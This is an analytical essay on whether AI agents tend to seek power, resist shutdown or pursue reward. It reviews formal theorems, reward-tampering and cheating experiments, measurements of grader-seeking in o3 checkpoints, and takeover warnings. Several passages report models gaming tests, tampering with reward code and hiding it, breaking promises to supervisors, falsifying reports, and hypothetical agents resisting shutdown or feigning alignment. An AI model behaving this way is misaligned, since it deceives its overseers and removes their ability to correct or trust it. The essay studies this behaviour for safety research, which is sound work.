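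The definition of power doesn't guarantee that seeking it is optimal. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. With random rewards, the second action is twice as likely to be optimal, because going through the more powerful state is a detour for most reward functions.

### Where reward enters

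The theorems don't need the reward framing, because no reward signal appears in their proofs and a robot that values being in the kitchen has the same optimal policy as one that is rewarded for being there. They do assume that each state has a fixed value and that the agent adds up the values of the states it visits. This excludes goals that no Markov reward can express, such as vacuuming one room and mopping the other, unless someone adds information to the states. The theorems also define "most" in terms of reward, by counting permutations of rewards among the model's states.

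Anyone who applies the theorems to a trained system and treats its training reward as its goal is using the reward framing again. Turner and colleagues proved their results only for optimal policies and expected later work to extend them to learned policies.

### Decision procedures that can be retargeted

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement that the agent be optimal. Its first example is the video game Pac-Man, simplified to three outcomes: the player dies to a ghost, eats a cherry or eats an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. Death is the best outcome in two of them, and eating one of the fruits is best in the other four.

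The same counting argument applies to any procedure whose choice depends on an adjustable setting. A procedure is $n$-retargetable from outcomes $A$ to outcomes $B$ if every setting that leads it to choose $A$ has $n$ permutations that lead it to choose $B$, and no two of these settings share any of those permutations. Turner and Tadepalli prove that at least $n$ times as many settings then favour $B$ as favour $A$. At the robot's fork $n$ is 3, which gives the ratio of 18 to 6. The earlier theorems guaranteed only that the assignments against shutdown would not be in the minority.

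Retargetability requires very little of the agent. A procedure that reads a number from 1 to 6 and goes to the ghost only on a 1 is retargetable, and so is one that picks an outcome at random. A procedure that always picks the ghost is not. This generality weakens the meaning of "power-seeking". The random procedure has no goal and tends to survive only because more of the outcomes involve survival.

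What the settings control also matters. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has five possible first moves. Suppose the player dies unless it first climbs down a ladder. For four in five reward functions, a procedure that maximises a reward attached to the first move will choose one of the other four moves and die. A procedure that maximises a reward attached to the screen it sees 1,000 steps later usually climbs down, because far more screens are possible if it lives. Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability over moves as less worrying and less useful than retargetability over outcomes.

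Turner and Tadepalli link the second kind to competence. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm for games, never learns to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no change to the rewards can direct it to anything outside. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms will stay for a key or leave for a sword, depending on which has the higher reward. They speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable and that different rewards would give a trained agent different internal goals. If they are wrong about internal goals, the theorem may still describe how changes to the reward affect behaviour, but it would not support conclusions about the agent's goals.

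### Goals compatible with training

Developers train a system until it behaves well, which rules out many goals that a random choice would allow. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask whether agents trained this way still tend to avoid shutdown. They assume that the agent learns a reward function, which may differ from the one its developers used. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. For the game-playing agent that ran to the right, this set includes both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level", because the coin was always at the end in training.

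Suppose the keypad robot learns its goal in one house and is then moved to an office, with no way back. It has never been in any of the office's states, so their rewards did not affect its training. Permuting those rewards therefore turns one compatible goal into another, and the same counting argument applies within the set of compatible goals. If the robot can reach $n$ states that it can keep returning to, and cares enough about the future, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. With three rooms, that is again three in four.

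The zero point of the reward scale matters here, as it did for AIXI's attitude to death. In this model the robot receives the shutdown state's reward only once, but receives a room's reward at every visit. With rewards of 1 to 4 and $\gamma=0.95$, "off" is worth at most 4 and the best room at least $3/(1-0.95)=60$, so the robot avoids shutdown under all 24 assignments. With rewards of −4 to −1, "off" is worth at least −4 and every room at most −20, so the robot always shuts down. Krakovna and Kramar rule this out by assuming that rewards are never negative. The original theorems don't need that assumption, because in their model the agent keeps receiving the shutdown state's reward at every step.

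A bigger assumption is that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. Under this assumption, a goal of cleaning houses and flooding offices is as likely as a goal of cleaning both. Trained networks do carry some of what they learn into new situations, though not always as their developers hope. Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice among the simplifications they want others to relax.

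### Resources without a count of goals

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents an earlier model in which the universe consists of separate regions and the agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to their final states. The model uses neither reward nor a count of goals. Resources determine which actions the agent can take. If the agent is indifferent to a region, can extract resources there without a net loss, and could achieve more elsewhere with those resources than without them, then every optimal strategy takes something from that region.

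A small version of their "Bit Universe" shows why. An agent wants the two bits in its workshop, both now 0, to be 1. It doesn't care about the two bits in a garden. Burning a bit destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and flipping a bit uses one unit. If the agent leaves the garden alone, it has to burn one workshop bit to flip the other, for a utility of 1. If it burns both garden bits, it can flip both workshop bits, for a utility of 2. Even if the agent cares a little about the garden, it will still burn bits there as long as nothing that happens in the garden could lower its utility by as much as 1.

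Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that a sufficiently powerful agent with no preferences about the region where people live would trade with them only while it gained more by trade than by force. They also argue that plentiful energy in space would give the agent no reason to leave Earth's energy alone, unless taking it uses up more than it yields. This is their reply to the suggestion that such an agent would go and use the resources of space instead.

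This result is closer than the others to what people fear because it concerns taking resources, not just staying on. But it assumes an agent that cares too little about the region, and gives no estimate of how likely such an agent is. In the model, the agent can also predict the effects of all its actions, and it exists outside its universe, which makes self-preservation awkward to represent.

### Thorstad's objections

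Thorstad makes three objections to the original theorems. One is that they support the wrong premise, since they show at most that systems with many different aims would avoid shutdown, not that these systems would disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal policies for patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They define power as being well placed to achieve one's goals, which would also be useful to an agent whose goal is to save the whales.

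Another objection is that the danger would be easy to remove. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. The agent can move from any of these states to any other but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. With nine Dreamland states in place of "off", the keypad robot would have 12 end states, and three in four assignments would send it to Dreamland.

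Defenders of the theorems could accept this, but then a harmless trap solves the problem. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all similar and value them about equally. Thorstad sympathises with this reply but points out that if the number of states in Dreamland doesn't predict whether an agent will go there, the fact that shutdown is a single state doesn't predict that an agent will avoid it either.

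Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. A graph from the original paper has eight states: shutdown, the start, three in a room on the left and three in a room on the right. An agent that values them, in that order, at (3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1) will shut down. If the first and last values are swapped, giving (1, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 3), the agent goes right. If the first and fourth are swapped instead, giving (2, 0, 0, 3, 2, 0, 1, 1), it goes left. These permutations matter only if the agent could easily have had such values.

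Thorstad draws a comparison with a person who can either help an old lady across the street, valued at 1, or rob her, valued at −100. Half the permutations of these two values favour robbery. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 makes 18 of the 24 permutations favour a crime, but the person is hardly more likely to have become a criminal. The comparison is strongest for systems that have learned something in training about what people value. It is weaker when training has had little influence on the relevant values, the situation Krakovna and Kramar assume.

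All three objections would still apply if the agent had a utility function over outcomes instead of a reward function. The permutation objection applies to any count of possible goals that ignores how systems acquire their goals, including Gallow's random desires and the random agents in Tarsney's analysis. Dreamland is a problem for any count in which the number of outcomes determines the result. Benson-Tilsen and Soares avoid both problems because they don't count goals or outcomes, but they have to assume the agent's indifference.

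### Counting different descriptions

Dreamland changes the robot's world, but the count can also change when the same world is described differently. The table gives the chance that a patient robot does best by avoiding shutdown if each listed outcome's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1.

| Outcomes in the model | Chance that avoiding shutdown is best |
|---|---|
| Off; kitchen, hall or storeroom | 3/4 |
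| Off; on | 1/2 |
| Off; any of the three rooms, with the light on or off | 6/7 |
| Nine Dreamland states; any of the three rooms | 1/4 |
| Off, then stored, repaired or scrapped by chance; any of the three rooms | 5/6 |

The first three rows can describe the same building and the same robot. They differ only in whether the modeller distinguishes the rooms and the lights. That choice alone changes the fraction from 1/2 to 6/7, so the fraction can't be a forecast of what a real robot will do.

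The last row shows a limit to this criticism. Splitting "off" into three outcomes doesn't make shutdown more attractive if the robot can't choose which one occurs, because shutdown is then worth the average of three random rewards, which seldom beats the best of three others. An option's appeal in the model depends on how many different results the robot can choose between, and Dreamland is attractive because the robot can keep choosing there.

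The count also changes if goals apply to whole histories, which Turner and Tadepalli's framework allows. Suppose the robot can comply with shutdown or stay on for ten more steps, with two possible actions at each. Complying leads to one history and staying on leads to $2^{10}=1{,}024$, so staying on is best for 1,024 in every 1,025 permutations. But most of these goals are something like turning left at step 14 and right at step 15, which nobody would want a robot to do.

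Any behaviour also maximises some utility function over histories. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Turner pointed out that humanity trivially maximises the function that gives 1 to the history that actually happens and 0 to every other. A robot that always obeys the off switch likewise maximises some such function. Widening the class of goals to all utility functions over histories makes resistance to shutdown look almost certain, but it rules out no behaviour.

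### What the theorems can still support

Turner now thinks that optimal policies are a misleading way to think about alignment, and has written that the original paper strongly makes the mistake of treating reward as what an agent optimises. Turner thinks the paper with Tadepalli makes this mistake less, and a footnote there already warns against it. Turner still considers the theorems informative about systems that do choose by results, such as how many diamonds a decision leads to. This change of mind is about the reward framing and does not affect the counting, which Thorstad objects to.

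One reply to Thorstad treats the count as a starting point, not a forecast. Turner and colleagues had granted that designers try to specify good reward functions, so a random one is a fair guess only when there is no other information. Tarsney uses random goals in the same way. A default tendency towards power then matters if developers can't be very confident before deployment that training has removed it. Tarsney thinks it is unclear whether that confidence will be hard to get. This reply makes the argument depend on how hard alignment is, which the theorems don't address.

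A better reply avoids the count. If the keypad robot can switch itself off from the corridor as well as from the fork, entering the corridor never leaves a patient robot worse off under any of the 24 assignments, and leaves it better off under 18 of them. This holds however finely the modeller divides the rooms, because the robot keeps all its options and adds more. Tarsney's strongest results, in which an agent with almost any utility function prefers the more powerful position, rely on this kind of comparison.

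The reply works only if the robot loses nothing by delay and doesn't mind disobeying. It also gives the robot only a temporary reason to stay on, since a robot that values "off" most would go through the corridor and then switch itself off. It doesn't answer Thorstad's first objection, because a robot can prefer to keep its options open whether or not its goals conflict with anyone else's.

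## Whether systems trained on reward come to pursue it

AIXI pursues reward because Hutter defined it that way, but no such definition applies to a language model trained with reward. Training changes the network's weights, and what the trained network pursues is an empirical question.

### One update

Suppose the cleaning robot runs on a small network, and the keypad now sends its number to a training program instead of to the robot. When the camera shows dirt, the robot vacuums with probability $p$ and otherwise drives on. A single parameter $\theta$ sets that probability:

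$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

Training starts at $\theta=0$, so $p$ is 0.5. The robot happens to vacuum, and the supervisor enters 1. The policy-gradient rule changes $\theta$ by a step size $\alpha$ (here 1) times the reward times the slope of $\log p$, which works out as $1-p$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\alpha\, r\,(1-p) = 0+1\times1\times0.5=0.5$$

The probability of vacuuming rises to 0.62, and a second success would raise it to 0.71. The calculation would be the same even if the network did not represent supervisors, keypads or rewards.

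Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) explains that, on longer tasks, basic policy-gradient training weights each action by the return that follows it. With $\gamma=0.95$, the robot gets a return of 16 for cleaning forever and about 18 for safely seizing the keypad. If the program subtracts a baseline of 16, ordinary cleaning gets a weight of zero on average and seizing the keypad gets about 2. Training would therefore strengthen seizing, but only after the robot had done it. If the untrained robot has a one-in-a-million chance of trying at each step, it has about a 1% chance of trying even once in 10,000 steps.

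### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues from this mechanism that deep reinforcement learning will not, in general, produce "reward optimizers". By this Turner means agents that reliably prefer reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. A cleaning robot of this kind would prefer a reward of 1 with a dirty floor to a reward of 0 with a clean one.

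A person might train a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press triggers an update that strengthens the computations active at that moment, which are mostly about trash. Later the robot learns that the button causes the updates. It could press the button itself, but it has no motive to do so, because training has never strengthened an interest in updates. It even has a motive to avoid the button, since pressing it would reinforce button-pressing and leave the robot caring less about trash.

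Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as strongly as it favours seeking reward. Some learning algorithms have been proven to end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner thinks these theorems have little bearing on real machines, because they assume an agent that tries everything, and a robot that did so would soon destroy itself.

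Turner concedes that some people do value reward for its own sake, and that training on a broad mix of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, since they help with tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets. Turner also admitted to not having analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model, which is now the usual case. A note from September 2023 restricts the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without learning to predict what its actions will lead to.

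### Systems that plan

The robot could instead have a learned model that predicts reward, and carry out whichever plan has the highest predicted total. If the model predicts a reward of 1 at every step after the robot seizes the keypad, the search will find that plan even if the robot has never touched the keypad. Turner's point about which computations past updates strengthened doesn't rule this out, because the designer programmed the robot to pursue predicted reward. Predicted reward can still differ from actual reward. A model trained only while the supervisor held the keypad may have learned that clean floors, rather than keypad entries, bring reward. Cohen and colleagues analysed this ambiguity.

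Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, argued in a comment on *Reward is not the optimization target* that training could produce a system that pursues reward even if nobody designs it to. A network that understands its situation and picks the actions it expects to earn reward will tend to outscore one that tries to complete the task. Suppose a robot that aims for clean floors earns 0.8 per step. Another aims for the rewards its supervisor enters, so it starts with the spots the supervisor checks and earns 0.84. Gradient descent would tend to favour the second robot for as long as the difference lasts.

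Steve Byrnes replied that if reward and task completion coincide early on, an agent may come to care about the task, and once it is clever enough it may avoid experiences that would change what it cares about. Christiano thought that in practice this would require reward to match the task almost perfectly. Lukas Finnveden added that human feedback rarely provides such a match, because an AI can nearly always score slightly higher by working out what the rater will like. The disagreement seems to depend mainly on how closely reward matches the task. Turner's argument is strongest where the grader is accurate and the agent can't predict its mistakes, but developers of capable language models can't count on either condition.

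### Goals that nobody rewarded

A trained system may also pursue something that is neither the reward nor what its designers wanted. In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but applies them to a goal that only happened to coincide with the intended one during training. The standard example is the game-playing agent that ran to the right instead of going for the coin. Højmark and colleagues compare it to a pneumonia classifier that learned to identify which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of detecting signs of the disease.

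Imagine that the robot trained only in houses where every clean floor was shiny:

| What the robot learned to pursue | In training | When it can reach the keypad | On a clean floor that is dull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean floors | Cleans | Keeps cleaning | Leaves it alone |
| The number entered | Cleans | Seizes the keypad | Does whatever the supervisor would score as 1 |
| Shiny floors | Cleans | Keeps cleaning | Polishes it |

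*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a more worrying possibility. Training searches for a network that scores well, and the network it finds may itself search for plans and rank them by its own goal. That goal is not guaranteed to match the one the developers trained for. If the network understood its situation, it might behave as the developers wished so that they would not change its goal. During training it would look like an agent that wanted reward, but it would seek reward only to protect its goal.

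### Gaming a test and changing the score

Specification gaming is much older than language models. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that played a boat-racing game in which it earned points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle and hit the same few targets as they reappeared, and it outscored human players without finishing the race.

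Reinforcement learning on coding tasks can teach language models to cheat in a similar way. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, in coding environments that rewarded cheating. They then gave it new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, its rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38%. They had taught other copies of the model a written constitution that forbade gaming any evaluation. These copies also learned to cheat at coding, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following the constitution. On short writing tasks, unlike those used in training, these copies still cheated less than the original model.

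In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that learns to game its tests goes on to tamper with its reward. They trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded flattery at first and more serious cheating later. Then they gave it access to the code that computed its reward, which they had never trained it to alter. It altered the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also tried to hide the change. A model that had not been trained on these tasks never altered the code in 100,000 trials. Training on gaming therefore did lead to tampering, but in about one trial in 700, and in a model that is now several generations old.

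Turner counts this result as support for the 2022 essay, because a model that could change its obviously flawed reward function almost never did. Some readers thought that widespread cheating had refuted the essay, but Turner replied that the term "reward hacking" covers two different things. One is specification gaming, such as writing the expected answers into a program so that it passes its tests. The other is wanting the reward signal itself, which was the essay's subject. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about AI, or it may want the reward as a means to something else.

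The distinction matters for *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* too. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), a model writes an answer $y$ and a grade $g$ between 0 and 1, and its reward is simply the grade:

$$\tilde R = g$$

The models inflated their own grades. They resemble a robot that already holds the keypad used to reward it, but the update rule is enough to explain what they did, without assuming that they wanted anything. Whenever a model happened to give itself a higher grade, the training program strengthened that response more.

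Turner now considers real reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022. Language models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so the training can strengthen reasoning about reward. Their training data also includes many descriptions of advanced AI as reward-seeking, and they may come to behave that way. Turner also expects that a developer could easily train a model to prioritise reward, or just tell it to.

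Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't turn a system into a reward optimizer unprompted. By Turner's criteria, a published demonstration would refute this if the system chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, without instructions or examples to that effect. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself. A stricter prediction is about models that have not picked up the idea from text about AI.

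### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Researchers can test whether a model serves its grader or its users by changing what it believes the grader rewards. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, did this with OpenAI in the July 2026 study by Højmark and colleagues. They measured reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

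If a prompt includes a statement about a model's grader, the model might treat the statement as false or identify it as a test. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that presented claims about what the grader rewarded as fact. None of the documents showed an AI acting on this information.

One new belief turned out not to be enough. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style may infer that users like it too, and adopt the style for their sake. So each set of documents gave the grader and another authority opposite preferences, and a second copy of the model learned the reverse. Write $R$ for how often a model's code shows feature $f$, $G_f$ for "the grader prefers $f$" and $D_{\neg f}$ for "the other authority prefers the opposite". The measure is

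$$\text{gap}=R(G_f, D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of 0, and one that always follows the grader has a gap of 1.

The features were matters of taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks and whether to build a list with a loop or a compact one-line "comprehension". The other authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please the grader, users and the leadership respectively, then tested whether the gaps showed which model was which. They did on short programming tasks, but on three other sets of tasks the method wrongly made the user-pleasing model appear to lean slightly towards the grader.

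They then tested four checkpoints from different stages in the training of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They made 36 altered copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of authorities and two directions, and ran them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap between the grader and every rival authority grew in the grader's favour from the early to the late checkpoint. The gaps between other authorities changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to authority. The growth in the grader's favour was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

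In another test, this one of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy had learned the opposite. At the early checkpoint, the first copy broke its promise 40% of the time and the second 24%. At the late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. The odds of a broken promise were thus about twice as high for the first copy as for the second early in training, and about 68 times as high late in training. A test in which the model could falsify a report to regulators gave a similar result.

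Højmark and colleagues also examined two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. One started from gpt-oss-120b, a larger relative of Khursheed's model, and the other from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model. The documents never mentioned the cheats the models had learned, yet both became more responsive to the grader's taste in code:

| Model | What the gap measures | Earlier | Later |
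|---|---|---|---|
| o3, early and late in training | Broken promises | 16 points | 78 points |
| gpt-oss-120b, before and after training to cheat | Use of comprehensions | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5, before and after training to cheat | Use of comprehensions | 2 points | 15 points |

The rise from 33 to 86 percentage points was measured on one feature and one set of tasks, and averaged over the grader's three rivals. It doesn't mean the model sought reward in 86% of what it did.

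### What the gap can't tell

The o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. Training on documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways, and *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives another reason for caution about the method. It found that documents presenting cheating as acceptable didn't stop wider misalignment once models had learned to cheat, although tests suggested that the models had absorbed the belief. Similar documents did have an effect when they taught a new association instead of overriding an old one. Teaching a model which quotation marks a grader prefers probably adds a new association, while teaching it whether honesty is rewarded may require overriding an existing belief. If the documents produced only shallow beliefs, however, that would be more likely to hide reward-seeking than to create it, and it wouldn't explain why the gap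 grew. Højmark and colleagues tested whether the growth occurred because later checkpoints absorbed documents better or reasoned for longer, and concluded that neither explained it.

The models' reasoning is consistent with this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a shorter account of the study, describes a case in which a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number. Stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had reported for OpenAI in March 2026 that o3 reasoned increasingly about how its tasks were scored or watched as training progressed. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which it said it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the run included no alignment training. Successful cheating remained very rare in that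 part of the training, so reasoning about graders can increase without much cheating to reinforce it.

Safety training may remove the habit or only its visible signs. On the task of falsifying reports, such reasoning fell from 54.9% of samples in the late checkpoint to 2.7% in the released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't tell whether the model had better motives or had stopped putting these thoughts into words. Anthropic has found signs of the second possibility in another model, Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one.

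Even a large gap doesn't show why a model seeks its grader's approval. The model might value approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval so that its developers won't modify it and it can pursue something else later. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, because in both cases the behaviour changes with the belief. For the keypad robot, their experiment is equivalent to changing what the robot thinks the supervisor enters a 1 for. It doesn't give the robot access to the keypad, so it can't show whether the robot would want a 1 that it had entered itself.

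### Wanting to be selected

If training does favour models that pursue their own success in training, they may pursue forms of success other than reward. Redwood Research calls all such models "fitness-seekers". One kind pursues a high reward for the current episode, meaning the stretch of actions that share a reward. Another pursues only the return on its present action. Language models usually receive a single reward at the end of an episode, so these two kinds would behave identically in ordinary training, but the second would have less reason to act now to help itself take control of anything later. A third kind aims to be the system that the developer ends up using, and will give up reward to achieve that.

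The differences would show in what *Fitness-Seekers* calls an honest test. Suppose the supervisor hands the robot the keypad in a sealed room and truthfully tells it that robots that use the keypad won't go into service. A robot that wants reward would use the keypad if it believed the supervisor. A robot that wants to go into service would hand it back, but so would a robot that wants clean floors, and an observer couldn't tell those two apart. Developers who keep retraining until no robot uses the keypad may therefore end up with robots that want to go into service, the kind that is hardest to detect.

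This is an argument about possible motives, not an experimental result. Redwood Research grants that the types are idealised and that it is far from certain any of them will arise. But the argument weakens the inference from the July study that a system whose behaviour follows its grader is coming to share AIXI's goal. Such a system might sacrifice reward to stay in use, which a pure reward maximiser would do only if it brought more reward later.

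### How well the reward framing fits

The reward framing fits systems that search for plans with the highest predicted reward, to the extent that their predictions are accurate. The evidence on language models supports a weaker claim, that some of them, in some settings, do what they believe a grader rewards even against the known wishes of users and developers. This tendency grew with training in the one production run that anyone has measured this way. This is more reward-seeking than Turner's essay led readers to expect. But no experiment has shown ordinary training producing a model that reliably prefers the reward signal to the task, and the closest test found tampering in about one trial in 700.

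Even if only the weaker claim is true, good behaviour under test is poor evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. The argument that an agent would seize its reward signal and defend it forever also requires the agent to value the signal wherever it comes from and far into the future. But the models in these studies responded to graders within single short tasks.

Christiano's recent warnings rely mainly on the weaker claim. He told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He linked the danger to training that rewards high scores instead of real help, and to models that are learning to game their grading. He also said in the lectures that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine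 governments*), which matches what Højmark and colleagues measured. His main example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code during a safety test and then deceived the project's maintainer. This example shows an agent pursuing an assigned task by unacceptable means, but it doesn't show whether the agent cared about a score.

Christiano's estimates of the risk of AI takeover are his own judgement. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" over three years if development continues at full speed. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking should help with the next few generations of models, but that no single current method has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. By "takeover" he means that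 AI systems pursuing goals make the decisions and people can't stop them. This definition doesn't specify the goals, so a system that pursued something other than reward could fit it equally well.

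## Definitions built on prediction, learning efficiency or curiosity

Several definitions of intelligence rate a system by how well it predicts, how efficiently it learns or how much it finds out, without mentioning reward. A robot that is intelligent in one of these senses might have no reason to seize its keypad, resist its off switch or seek power. Whether it has a reason depends on where the definition puts the goal, and some of these definitions contain no goal.

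### Prediction and compression

Ray Solomonoff's universal predictor, from 1964, is roughly AIXI without the planning. It forecasts with the same kind of weighted mixture of computable hypotheses. In the notation of *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, the mixture is

$$\xi(x)=\sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,\nu(x)$$

where $x$ is the record so far, $\nu(x)$ is the probability that hypothesis $\nu$ gives to it, and the weight $w_\nu$ is usually $2^{-K(\nu)}$. The forecast for the next symbol is $\xi$ of the longer record divided by $\xi$ of the present one.

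Suppose a predictor watches the keypad and has only two hypotheses. The simpler one, with a weight of 2/3, is that the keypad always sends 1. The other, with a weight of 1/3, is that it sends 1 four times in five. After three 1s in a row, the predictor gives another 1 a 96% chance. A single 0 would refute the simpler hypothesis, and the predicted chance of a 1 would drop to 80%.

A predictor that predicts a record well can also be used to compress it. A good code can store the record $x$ in about $-\log_2 \xi(x)$ bits, where $\xi(x)$ is the probability the predictor assigns to it, so a higher probability gives a shorter file. If the predictor uses the true probabilities of the supervisor's keypad entries, each entry takes 0.72 bits on average, and 1,000 entries fit into about 722 bits. If Solomonoff's predictor gives each hypothesis $\nu$ a weight of $2^{-K(\nu)}$, its file is at most $K(\nu)$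 bits longer than the file produced using $\nu$ alone, regardless of the record's length.

The predictive standard compares forecasts with a record of what happened, and it doesn't rank a 1 above a 0 or a clean floor above a dirty one. Ma and Narayanan (2026) point out in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* that a purely predictive model represents how its symbols are related but not which are good or bad. A pure predictor can forecast that the supervisor will switch it off at step 10, but the forecast gives it no reason to prevent the shutdown.

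By contrast, an agent that acts to reduce its future prediction error has an incentive to seize the keypad. Over 100 steps, it would accumulate about 72 bits of error if it left the keypad alone, but it could perfectly predict a keypad it had seized. Genewein and colleagues add that an oracle (a system that only answers questions) with this goal would have an incentive to manipulate its users into asking questions with more predictable answers. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent used the delusion box because its goal was also about its own future inputs.

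### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build advanced AI that predicts without acquiring such a goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the proposed system, Scientist AI. Its world model generates theories that explain the data and, like Solomonoff's predictor, favours short ones. Its inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories. If two equally plausible theories disagree about whether a new floor cleaner is toxic, the system reports a 50% chance of harm, whereas a system that had settled on one theory might report none.

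The proposal divides agency into intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others). Scientist AI is supposed to be highly intelligent but have no goals, and its only action is to state probabilities. It starts afresh with each question, so it can't carry a plan over to the next.

Human writing is hard to train such a system on, because people write with purposes. A model that imitates people might plead to stay on when someone threatens to switch it off, because a person would. *The Scientist AI*, an overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues from the organisation LawZero, proposes attributing claims to their sources before training. If the internet filled with pages saying that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would learn to say so too, while Scientist AI would learn that many people had written it and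 would treat the shape of the Earth as a separate question.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) also requires training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that every update depends only on a fixed dataset and prior. This rules out the usual kind of reinforcement learning. Developers may not select a version of the predictor because its answers had good effects, or even because its forecasts turned out well after release.

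Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its answers would make a specified harm too likely even when a safety filter checks them. They then bound the chance that training produces one:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

To define $R$, sort all the predictors that random initialisation could produce by how well they fit the training objective. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous ones at any level of fit. $C$ is the most by which training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a million and $C$ were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a thousand. (Those two numbers are invented.)

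The argument depends on $C$ and $R$ being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is small because serious harm would require many wrong answers that fit together, which rarely happens by accident. They expect $C$ to be small because training contains no signal about consequences that could favour the dangerous predictors. Both arguments are plausible, but nobody can check them against a finished system because LawZero is still building it. The bound also doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse or any agent that someone builds around the predictor.

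### Forecasts that change what happens

Even a predictor with no goals affects the world if people act on its answers. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed, and whose investors will also read the answer. If the answer is 0.1, they hold back and the chance is 0.1. If it is 0.9, the start-up attracts money and effort and the chance is 0.9. An answer of 0.8 would also come true, but only precariously.

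All three answers are accurate once announced, so the oracle can't choose between them on accuracy alone. An oracle that minimised its expected error would avoid 0.8, because that answer leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, the same as an entry on the keypad, while the other two leave 0.47 bits each. If a more extreme answer would also be accurate once announced, the oracle would choose it, regardless of the consequences for the founder.

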